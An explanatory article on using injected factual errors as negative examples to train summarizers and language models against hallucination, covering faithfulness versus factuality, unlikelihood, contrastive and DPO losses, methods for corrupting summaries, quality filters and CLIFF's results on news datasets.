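# Training on factual errors: injected hallucinations as negative examples for factuality and faithful summarization

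## What is a factual-error negative, and how does a model learn from it?

A factual-error negative is a text with a factual error, used to train a language model to hallucinate less. Researchers use "hallucination" for errors in fluent text, such as a summary that changes who did what in an article, or an answer that gives a date the model has no basis for. One way to reduce these errors is to show the model the negative alongside a correct text and adjust the model so that the correct text gains probability relative to the negative.

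The errors in a negative can be injected, meaning that a rule or a language model added them to a correct text on purpose, or natural, meaning that a model made them during ordinary generation. Text is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as an edited human summary. Many methods use preference pairs, each with a chosen response and a rejected response. In a sampled-and-verified pair, both responses are the model's own outputs, and another model or procedure, called the verifier, checks their facts to determine which is chosen.

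### Faithful, true, both or neither

The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the kinds of error with one short article. The article says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and run successful clinical trials. The article also says that a COVID-19 vaccine will probably not be ready this year, although trials have begun.

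A correct summary would be "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." A corrupted one would be "The FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." They differ by one word and read equally well. Other sentences, some of them adapted from the survey, fail in other ways:

| Sentence in the summary | Agrees with the article? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Yes | Yes |
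| The FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | No (intrinsic error) | No |
| China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | No (extrinsic error) | Yes |
| China has not started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | No (extrinsic error) | No |
| The first Ebola outbreak was in 2014. | Yes | No |

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, even if the source is wrong, while factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. The sentence about China's trials was true when the article appeared, but it is unfaithful because the article never mentions China. The sentence about the 2014 outbreak is faithful to the article, but both are wrong because the first known Ebola outbreaks were in 1976.

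An intrinsic error misstates something in the source, and an extrinsic error adds something the source does not support. Both terms follow *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article covers a London mayoral race without giving the year, but the journalist's summary and a GPT model's summary both add "2016". The year is correct, but it is still an extrinsic addition. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they are true, though they note that researchers had no consensus on this. More than 70% of the summaries by models of that time contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. However, Li and colleagues cite work in which more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual, so the share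 of true additions probably depends a good deal on the model and on what one counts.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors is also blurry. Suppose the summary dates the approval to 2017. The article contradicts this, which suggests an intrinsic error, but "2017" appears nowhere in the article. In *CLIFF*, one of the early attempts to train summarizers against corrupted summaries, Cao and Wang (2021) had annotators label words as extrinsic if they were absent from the source and Wikipedia could not confirm them. Under that rule, the wrong year would be extrinsic.

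Grounding, by contrast, is a property of the model's behaviour, so no single text can reveal it. A model's output is grounded if it depends on the source and changes when the source changes. We can test for this with a counterfactual document, which is a source altered to state something false. If the Ebola article is altered to date the approval to 2016, a grounded summarizer writes 2016, but a model relying on memorized facts writes 2019. The original article does not expose this failure, because the model's summary of it is still faithful.

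### What correct texts leave out

Ordinary training uses correct texts only. It maximizes the probability of the reference text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reference summary, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the model with parameters $\theta$. All logarithms are natural.

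After the words "The FDA", this loss raises the score of "approved" and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to the probability that word already had. It lowers "rejected", but also "licensed" and "cleared", which would have been fine. Nothing in the data separates a false alternative from a true paraphrase, so the training has no direct signal against fluent errors. Cao and Wang note that maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee that the model will distinguish references from incorrect summaries. The references can make things worse, because, as Maynez and colleagues observe, journalists' summaries often include true information that is missing from the article. A model that imitates them learns to add details without having the journalists' knowledge.

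*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a question without a source document: where was the cellist Yo-Yo Ma born? A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is extremely high whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, gets a lower loss. Training text can also contain misconceptions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

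*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task, in which a detector must decide whether a language model ever produces false statements. In this setting, a possible world is a set of true statements, and the detector has a countable list of candidate worlds. It receives an endless sequence of true statements from the actual world, and it succeeds if its verdict is correct from some finite step onward. The paper proves that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from true statements alone, and for most collections of worlds no learner can. This is because true statements can rule out a candidate world that omits some of them, but not one that contains them all and some false statements too.

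If the detector instead receives every statement with a label, true or false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector only has to report a hallucination as soon as the model outputs a statement labelled false.

This theorem is about detection, not generation, and its setting is heavily idealized, with perfect labels, no prompts and no limit on computation. Karbasi and colleagues see it as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but that goes too far if the model being trained is a generator. As they report, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, in the same framework, a generator can learn to produce new true statements from true examples alone. Such a generator may produce only a narrow range of truths, and requiring breadth makes the problem harder, in some cases as hard as identification. The theorem is therefore a good argument for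 giving labelled errors to verifiers but a much weaker one for giving them to summarizers, and whether summarizers benefit is an empirical question.

### Three losses that use negatives

The most direct option is unlikelihood training, due to Welleck and colleagues, which penalizes the model for giving probability to unwanted tokens. For a negative text $y^-$ the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

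where $y^-_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the negative, $y^-_{<t}$ is the part before it, and the sum runs over the tokens to discourage. A token with probability 0.9 costs 2.30, and a token with probability 0.01 costs only 0.01, so the pressure falls where the model is confident. A developer adds this to the ordinary loss with some weight. One difficulty is the choice of tokens. If the sum covers the whole corrupted sentence, it also penalizes "The FDA" and "vaccine", which belong in the correct summary. Restricting the sum to "rejected" avoids this but requires knowing where the error is. That is easy when someone put the error there and harder when a model made it unprompted.

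A contrastive loss works on the model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes for a text. It pulls the representations of good texts together and pushes those of bad texts away. In the form that Cao and Wang use, two correct summaries $i$ and $j$ of the same article contribute the term

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent summaries $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The sum in the denominator runs over every other summary $k$ of the article, correct or erroneous, so a corrupted summary that resembles summary $i$ raises the loss. Cao and Wang add up the terms for all pairs of correct summaries, taking each pair in both orders, and divide by the number of pairs. The vectors come from the last layer of the decoder. Cao and Wang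 tried averaging over all tokens and over named entities only, among other options. The temperature $\tau$, which they fix at 1, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

The contrastive loss needs at least two correct summaries per article, and most datasets have one. Cao and Wang make a second by translating the reference into German and back, and they keep it if it introduces no new named entity. Suppose the two correct summaries have similarity 0.9, and one corrupted summary has similarity 0.8 to the first. The loss term for the first is then $\log(1 + e^{-0.1})$, or 0.64. If training lowers the corrupted summary's similarity to 0.2, the term falls to 0.40. The formula contains no word probabilities, so it affects what the model writes indirectly. Cao and Wang add this loss, with equal weight, to the ordinary one that teaches the model to write.

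Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, returns to probabilities and compares two whole texts. For one preference pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\bigr), \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

and training minimizes the average of this over all pairs. The prompt is $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (w and l for winning and losing). The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. So $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen text's log-probability since training began, $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected text, and their difference is the margin. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between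 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ governs how far the model may drift from the reference.

The formula comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For any reward function $r$, the best model under that penalty satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and takes a great deal of computation to estimate. A comparison between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and developers can train on the pairs directly without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on models of up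 to 6 billion parameters.

### The same loss with a less likely correct text

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and some made-up log-probabilities for a pair of summaries. Both outcomes below start from the same reference model.

| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen text | −42 | −40 | −45 |
| Log-probability of the rejected text | −43 | −47 | −52 |
| Margin gained over the reference | 0 | 6 | 6 |
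| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In outcome A, the chosen text gains 2 and the rejected text loses 4, so the margin is $2 - (-4) = 6$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.6, $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.646, and the loss is $-\log 0.646$, or about 0.44. In outcome B, the chosen text loses 3 and the rejected text loses 9, so the margin is $-3 - (-9) = 6$ and the loss is also 0.44. The losses are equal because the loss depends only on the margin, even though the correct summary becomes about seven times as likely as before in outcome A and drops to about a twentieth of its old probability in outcome B.

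Outcome B is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares test-set probabilities before and after DPO and finds that both chosen and rejected responses become much less likely. When both texts lose probability, other texts must gain it, and they can be worse than either. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the chosen text's probability "likelihood displacement" and reproduces it with a single prompt and one-word answers. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run, across three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the smallest model, OLMo-1B, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

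Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The problem may also affect training on injected errors, since a summary with one altered word differs very little from the original. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used factual errors, and similarity measures based on the words alone did not identify the harmful pairs. A measure derived from the model's hidden layers did. Filtering out pairs that scored high on this measure prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an ordinary training term for the chosen text.

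When the two texts in a DPO pair differ by one word, the tokens before that word are identical, so they contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel. The training signal comes only from the altered word ("approved" against "rejected") and whatever follows it. This avoids unlikelihood training's problem of penalizing correct words. But the loss falls just as well if the model learns some other trait of edited text. One can check for this shortcut with a source-blind baseline, a classifier that must tell correct from corrupted texts without seeing the article.

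### How researchers score factual accuracy

Older scores such as ROUGE count the words that a summary shares with a human reference, so one wrong word barely changes the score. Researchers therefore use other measures too. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether the source implies the summary. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, have a model answer them from the article, and compare the answers; some generate the questions from the article instead. Longer texts are often scored by the share of their atomic claims (single checkable statements) that are supported. Tian and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to extract the claims from a biography and a small Llama model to check each one against Wikipedia. The share alone can favor short texts, since a biography with one safe claim scores 100%, so they also count the correct and incorrect claims. Language-model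 judges read an answer and grade it against instructions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses such a judge to grade free-form answers about long PDF documents against a rubric. These alternatives to ROUGE all rely on models that make mistakes, and if the same verifier selects the training pairs and grades the result, its mistakes affect both training and evaluation.

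Human annotation is the usual way to measure factuality, but it is slow. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators judge each of 2,500 article-summary pairs and mark every unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic. Tian and colleagues cite a cost of about $2,000 to fact-check 505 biographies, at roughly nine minutes each for a professional. Annotators also disagree. In Cao and Wang's study, agreement between the two annotators was 0.35 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between systems in human ratings may be unreliable.

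The problem persists in current frontier models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort.

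Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines that rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, and it answered about 5% of all questions incorrectly. The test has 3,000 open-answer questions and allows no tools. It also provides no source document, so it measures factuality but not faithfulness.

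## How are factual errors put into a correct text?

Most methods for injecting errors start from a correct sentence and change a small part of it. The examples below illustrate each procedure by altering the same correct summary of the Ebola article, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." They are written by hand, and the real systems might pick other words. Researchers designed some of these procedures to train verifiers and others to train summarizers, but the corrupted sentences can serve either purpose.

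### Swapping names and numbers

The simplest procedures are fixed rules. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wrote several to train a verifier called FactCC. They had found that summarizers most often got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, and the rules imitate those errors.

FactCC's training data starts from single sentences taken from news articles, so the article supports each sentence before the edit. A named-entity tagger, a program that finds names, dates and quantities, lists the entities in the sentence and in the whole article. The rule then replaces a random entity in the sentence with a random one of the same type from the article. The two types are names and numbers, and dates count as numbers. The Ebola article also mentions 2014, so one result is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014."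 This is an intrinsic error because it misuses a date from the article.

The pronoun rule swaps a pronoun for another of the same grammatical kind, such as "his" for "your". The negation rule adds or removes "not" after an auxiliary verb like "was" or "has". Neither applies to the Ebola sentence, which has no pronoun and no auxiliary verb. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of factuality metrics, uses a negation rule that accounts for the verb's tense, which could give "The FDA did not approve the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." FactCC's procedure also duplicates or deletes random words in both correct and incorrect examples, to make the verifier robust to clumsy model output. The procedure produced about a million examples, half of them incorrect, at very little cost.

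One weakness is that FactCC's group of names mixes people, places and institutions. In a published example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said", which a reader can reject without reading the article. Cao and Wang therefore swap only entities of the same type, such as a person for a person, and make one negative for each entity in the reference summary. In the Ebola sentence, 2014 can replace 2019, but nothing can replace the FDA because the article mentions no other organization.

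Swaps from within the article produce only intrinsic errors. *GO FIGURE* produces extrinsic ones by drawing the replacement from entities in all the dataset's articles, which could give "NASA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." A swap needs little more than a tagger, but it doesn't change the verb and cannot add a new detail, which is why *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) calls the whole family "entity-centric." Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to write a rule for. Rules for single sentences also miss errors that depend on several sentences, such as a wrong order of events.

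### Letting a language model fill the gap

Another method is to blank out part of the sentence and have a language model complete it. Cao and Wang use BART, a model trained to restore damaged text. They blank out one entity at a time and take three completions for each. They don't give BART the article, so it fills the blank with whatever is generally plausible. If the blank covers "2019", the result might be "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in Liberia." In Cao and Wang's own example, an owl found starving in Flintshire becomes one found in "a field in South Yorkshire". These are extrinsic errors, and because a completion can be several words long, they include invented details as well as wrong names.

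To change relations too, Cao and Wang use a parser to find grammatical links between words, then blank out both ends of a link. With "approved" and "the first Ebola vaccine" blanked out, BART could write "The FDA recalled two blood pressure drugs in 2019." This changes what happened, but the sentence is no longer about Ebola. Cao and Wang warn that a summarizer can easily detect this change of topic, which makes the negative example less useful for training.

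In regeneration, a summarizer reads the article and continues the correct summary from some entity or relation onward. It samples each token from the most probable ones that together make up 70% of the probability. Given "The FDA approved the first", it might continue with "COVID-19 vaccine in March 2020". This continuation combines an intrinsic error (the article mentions a COVID-19 vaccine but says it is not ready) with an invented date. Regenerated text stays closer to the article's topic than filled blanks do. However, developers cannot choose which error they get, and a human wrote the opening words, so the result can differ from what the summarizer would write unaided.

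Cao and Wang's fourth kind of negative involves no editing. They have the summarizer generate complete summaries and keep those in which it gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number. In one football summary, the model gave probability 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was an error, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was missing from the article but true. The errors in these summaries come from the summarizer itself, but a low probability is only an indirect sign of an error.

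### Finding the words that carry the facts

Facts do not only reside in names and dates. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CO2Sum*, use a small language model, a compressed version of GPT-2, to find the important words before replacing them:

1. Delete stretches of up to three words from the summary, and repeat this up to three times, which gives many shortened versions.
2. Rank the shortened versions by how probable they are as text, and keep the best few.
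3. Among these, choose the version that best predicts what comes next in the article. For this, the method finds the article sentence that matches the summary most closely and takes the sentence after it.
4. Treat the words in the chosen version as the factual ones, and replace some of them with words from the article that have similar embeddings (vectors that represent a word's meaning).

The next sentence of the Ebola article describes how scientists developed the vaccine. The words "FDA approved Ebola vaccine" probably predict that sentence about as well as the full summary does, so they count as factual. Replacing "Ebola" with its nearest neighbour in the article could give "The FDA approved the first COVID-19 vaccine in 2019."

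Unlike an entity swap, this method can change verbs and ordinary nouns. In one illustration, Liu and colleagues replace "letter" with "request". The replacements all come from the article, though, so the method cannot add outside information. Replacing words one by one can also break the grammar or leave the facts unchanged, as when "vaccine" becomes "vaccines". In training, changing 15% of the words worked best, and changing 40% gave no clear gain over using no negatives.

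### Editing the meaning instead of the words

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFACT*, avoid some of the grammar problems by editing a graph of the sentence's meaning, known as an Abstract Meaning Representation. In the graph for the Ebola summary, "approve" is the central node. Labelled links connect it to the one who approves (the FDA), the thing approved (the vaccine) and the time (2019). One model converts the sentence into this graph, a program changes the graph, and another model writes a new sentence from the result. The changes produce five types of error:

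| Error type | Change to the graph | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Add or remove a negation, or use an antonym | The FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | Exchange the two roles, or replace a name or number | The first Ebola vaccine approved the FDA in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Replace a time or place, or make a possibility stronger | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
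| Discourse link | Reverse an order of events or a cause and its effect | The FDA approved the vaccine five years before the outbreak. |
| Out of article | Add a name, time or place that the article lacks | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2016. |

The discourse-link edit requires a longer original sentence, such as "The FDA approved the vaccine five years after the outbreak." Blank-filling rarely produces this type of error. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify 1,000 negatives from Falsesum, an earlier blank-filling system, it found only five discourse-link errors. These errors still seem valuable for training verifiers. They make up 3.7% of the AMRFact data, but removing them lowered the verifier's accuracy from 68.2% to 63.4%, a larger drop than from removing any other type.

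The method needs a parser, a text generator and a database of antonyms, and a parsing or generation error can spoil the sentence. It works on single sentences, so Qiu and colleagues leave out errors in which a pronoun refers to the wrong person. The edits are also small, so the method can't produce long invented passages.

### Asking a language model for the error

A developer can also instruct a language model to write the error. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a method for training small summarizers, does this in two steps. It first extracts the entities with a tagger and has a language model supply "a close but different value" for each, so that 2019 might become 2018. It then has Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase one or more sentences and add details. The result could be "After years of urgent research, the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2018, which brought relief to hospitals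 across West Africa." This sentence is fluent but contains the wrong year and an unsupported claim.

Lakara and colleagues count the wrong values as intrinsic errors, although 2018 would be extrinsic under Cao and Wang's labelling rule. They control the strength of the extrinsic part by how many sentences they paraphrase, with one for a low level and between half and all of them for a high level. They try to keep the style close to the original so that the summarizer cannot use style as a shortcut.

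The published paraphrasing prompt tells the model to preserve the meaning and invites "relevant details or insights that align with the original intent", but it never requests false information. It also includes only the sentence, not the article. An added detail may therefore be true, too vague to check, or in the article by coincidence. Lakara and colleagues write that they ensure every sample contains a hallucination, but they do not describe checking the finished text. More explicit instructions would help, and a capable model could probably write any of the error types above on request. But the developer still depends on the model to follow the instructions, and the model's writing habits may leave traces throughout the rejected text.

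### Mixing in a model that cannot see the source

*SCOPE* does not edit the correct text at all. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, generate a new text from two models that take turns at random. They fine-tune a pre-trained model on half of a dataset, and then use it together with the original pre-trained model to write negatives for the other half. The fine-tuned model sees the source, and the pre-trained model sees only the words written so far. Each token comes from

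$$y_t^- \sim (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{\text{ft}}(\cdot \mid x, y^-_{<t}) + \alpha_t\,p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}), \qquad \alpha_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\alpha)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y^-_{<t}$ is the negative text so far, $p_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the pre-trained one. With probability $\alpha$, the variable $\alpha_t$ is 1 and the next token comes from the model without the source. Otherwise $\alpha_t$ is 0 and the token comes from the model with the source.

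Suppose the text so far is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in". The model with the source might give "2019" a probability of 0.96, and the model without it 0.04. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the overall probability of "2019" is $0.5 \times 0.96 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.50$, so half the time the sentence continues with something else. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the overall probability is 0.87. The effect builds up over a sentence. Over 12 tokens, the chance that every token comes from the model with the source is 28% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 0.02% at $\alpha = 0.5$. Both models also continue from any mistake already in the text.

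Duong and colleagues show this with a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874. At $\alpha = 0$, the output is accurate. At 0.1, it adds that Chamberlain was the first governor elected by popular vote, which the table does not support. At 0.4, it describes Chamberlain as the first woman elected governor in the United States, in 1876. At 0.8, it is about a Japanese amateur astronomer.

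The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets how much the negative differs from the source. When $\alpha$ is too low, the negatives resemble the model's normal output so closely that preference training also lowers the probability of the correct texts, and the model starts to repeat itself. When it is too high, the negatives are so easy to tell from the correct texts that the model learns little. Duong and colleagues found that values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

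The method needs only two versions of the same model, with no tagger or parser, and it works as easily on tables as on articles. It produces both intrinsic and extrinsic errors, but developers cannot choose an error's type or location, or be sure that the text contains one. Because the whole text is new, it can differ from the reference in style and content as well as accuracy.

### Removing the support

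All of these methods change the text that the model should reject, but the source can be changed instead. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that receives a list of arguments for and against a proposal and has to present all of them and no others. They took error-free responses and removed one argument from the list, so that the same argument in the response now counted as a hallucination. They also added an argument that the response did not contain, which made the response incomplete. This turned 312 error-free examples into 667 examples with errors.

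In the Ebola case, one would delete the approval date from the article and keep "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" unchanged. The sentence is still true, fluent and on topic, but the article should no longer support it. The rest of the article needs checking too, because if it still says that approval came five years after the 2014 outbreak, a reader can work out the year. This is less of a problem when the source is a list of separate arguments, though two arguments may overlap.

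This method has the advantage of using the same response as both a correct and an incorrect example, so a baseline that does not see the source cannot tell them apart. It suits verifiers better than DPO, which would also require a new correct response for the reduced source. Removing material from the source produces only unsupported claims. Contradictions require replacing facts in the source, and removal also cannot produce slight distortions, such as "unanimity" where the source has "consensus". Chang and colleagues trained a classifier on these artificial errors and tested it on natural ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 on entire invented arguments but 0.85 on a mixed group of partial and ambiguous errors.

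### Edits that fail, and filters against them

An edit can fail to introduce an error. FactCC's rule for names could replace "FDA" with "US", and the sentence would still be correct. A tagger that treats "FDA" and "US Food and Drug Administration" as different organizations could swap one for the other, which would leave the meaning unchanged. Other edits produce true sentences that the article does not support. If a corpus-wide swap replaces "The FDA" with "The European Commission", the sentence remains true because the Commission approved the same vaccine in November 2019. Such a sentence is a valid negative example for faithfulness, but training on it as a negative for factuality would discourage a true statement.

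Other edits make the sentence incoherent or change its topic, so a model can learn to reject it without checking the facts. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the coherence of 200 negatives on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.01 for AMRFact and 2.24 for FactCC, so even AMRFact's negatives were only moderately coherent. The original text can also contain unsupported claims. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* points out that these methods treat the reference summary as factual. Where journalists' summaries include information from outside the article, both the chosen and the rejected text may be unfaithful.

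Cao and Wang filter their model-written negatives with simple checks. A completion for a blanked or regenerated entity must contain at least one entity that is absent from both the article and the reference. A completion for a relation must contain a grammatical relation absent from both, with synonyms counted as matches. These checks remove completions that restore the original, but they also let through some true sentences. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019" passes because the date is new, and "The FDA gave the first Ebola vaccine the green light in 2019" passes because it contains new relations. The entity check also discards some good negatives. If BART fills the blank with 2014, the sentence is false, but the check removes it because 2014 is in the article.

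AMRFact's filter tests for meaning and relevance. It keeps a corrupted summary $S^-$ of an article $D$, made from the correct summary $S^+$, only if

$$N(S^+, S^-) < 0.9 \quad \text{and} \quad B(D, S^-) > -1.8$$

$N$ is an entailment model's estimated probability that the correct summary implies the corrupted one. A score above 0.9 suggests that the edit did not change the meaning. $B$ is BARTScore, the average log-probability per token that a BART model assigns to the corrupted summary given the article. The limit of −1.8 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.17, and a lower score suggests that the corrupted summary is no longer closely related to the article.

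This filter is strict. Qiu and colleagues generated 141,570 negatives, and about 7,900 ended up in the final dataset, or 6%. They then trained verifiers on the data with and without filtering, and did the same with the data from FactCC and Falsesum. Accuracy here is the average over correct and incorrect summaries, so guessing gives 50%:

| Training data | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| AMRFact | 61.1% | 68.2% |
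| FactCC | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| Falsesum | 52.6% | 56.0% |

Without the filter, AMRFact's verifier scores below the one trained on filtered FactCC data, so the filter appears to matter at least as much as the way the errors are made. However, Qiu and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds to maximize accuracy on the validation part of the same benchmark. The filter also shrinks each dataset more than tenfold, and a comparison with random subsets of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from selection. The experiment tested only verifiers, so summarizers may not benefit equally.

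The filter can also make mistakes. Its entailment test compares the corrupted summary with the correct summary, not with the article. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine five years after the 2014 outbreak" would probably pass as a negative because the short summary does not imply it, even though the article supports it. BARTScore gives higher scores to words that the article makes likely, so it may remove many invented details, although out-of-article errors still make up 16% of the final data. Qiu and colleagues also examined 50 unfaithful summaries that their verifier had accepted and found that 14 contained information from outside the article, which was true in 8 cases. They suggest training on more negatives that are true but unsupported, which can be made by removing the support from the source.

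*SCOPE* does not filter individual negatives. Duong and colleagues argue that detecting unfaithful text automatically is itself hard, and they rely on the choice of $\alpha$ to make most negatives unfaithful enough.

| Method | Example | Typical errors | Cannot produce | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based swaps and negation | Kryściński and colleagues | Wrong name, number or pronoun; reversed claim | Invented details | Entity tagger |
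| Same-type swap | Cao and Wang | Wrong name or number from the article | Wrong relations, invented details | Entity tagger |
| Blank-filling | Cao and Wang | Invented names, details and relations | Errors tied closely to the article | Tagger, parser, BART |
| Regeneration after a correct opening | Cao and Wang | Mixed | Errors of a chosen type | Summarizer, tagger, parser |
| Similar-word replacement | Liu and colleagues | Wrong words from the article | Outside information | Small language model, embeddings |
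| Graph edits | Qiu and colleagues | Wrong relation, entity, time, order or cause | Wrong pronoun references, long inventions | Parser, text generator, antonym database |
| Prompted corruption | Lakara and colleagues | Close but wrong values, unsupported claims | A guaranteed error without a further check | Tagger, instruction-following model |
| Mixture decoding | Duong and colleagues | Mixed, more severe as $\alpha$ rises | Errors of a chosen type or place | Pre-trained and fine-tuned model |
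| Removal of support | Chang and colleagues | Unsupported claims | Contradictions, slight distortions | Source made of separable facts |

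## Do summarizers trained against corrupted summaries make fewer errors?

Summarizers trained against corrupted summaries made modestly fewer errors on some news datasets. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2023, when researchers used contrastive losses to train BART and PEGASUS, two summarizers with about 400 and 570 million parameters. These models are small by current standards, and preference tuning has since largely replaced contrastive losses. But the experiments compared many kinds of negative examples under the same conditions and revealed problems with automatic metrics that also affect newer methods.

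### CLIFF on two news datasets

Cao and Wang trained BART and PEGASUS on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and on CNN/DailyMail, whose longer summaries stay closer to the article's wording. Li and colleagues report in their survey that about 30% of summaries from leading models of the period were unfaithful, but XSum was harder. After ordinary training, Cao and Wang's annotators found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's.

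In CLIFF's main setup, the model compares the reference summary and its back-translation with four or five randomly chosen negatives per article. It averages each summary's vectors over all tokens, then passes the average through a small extra network before the comparison. Models without this network produced more nonsensical and repetitive text.

Many back-translations failed the check for new names and altered quotations. Those that passed covered 89% of the training articles in XSum but only 32% in CNN/DailyMail. For the remaining articles, the loss has no pair of correct summaries to pull together.

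The main metric, QuestEval, is the harmonic mean of two scores, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. One measures how well questions generated from the summary can be answered from the article, and the other measures how well questions generated from the article can be answered from the summary. On XSum, BART scored 33.09 with ordinary training and 33.35 with CLIFF's best single strategy, while PEGASUS rose from 32.50 to 33.21. On CNN/DailyMail, BART rose from 50.94 to 51.05 and PEGASUS from 50.21 to 51.17.

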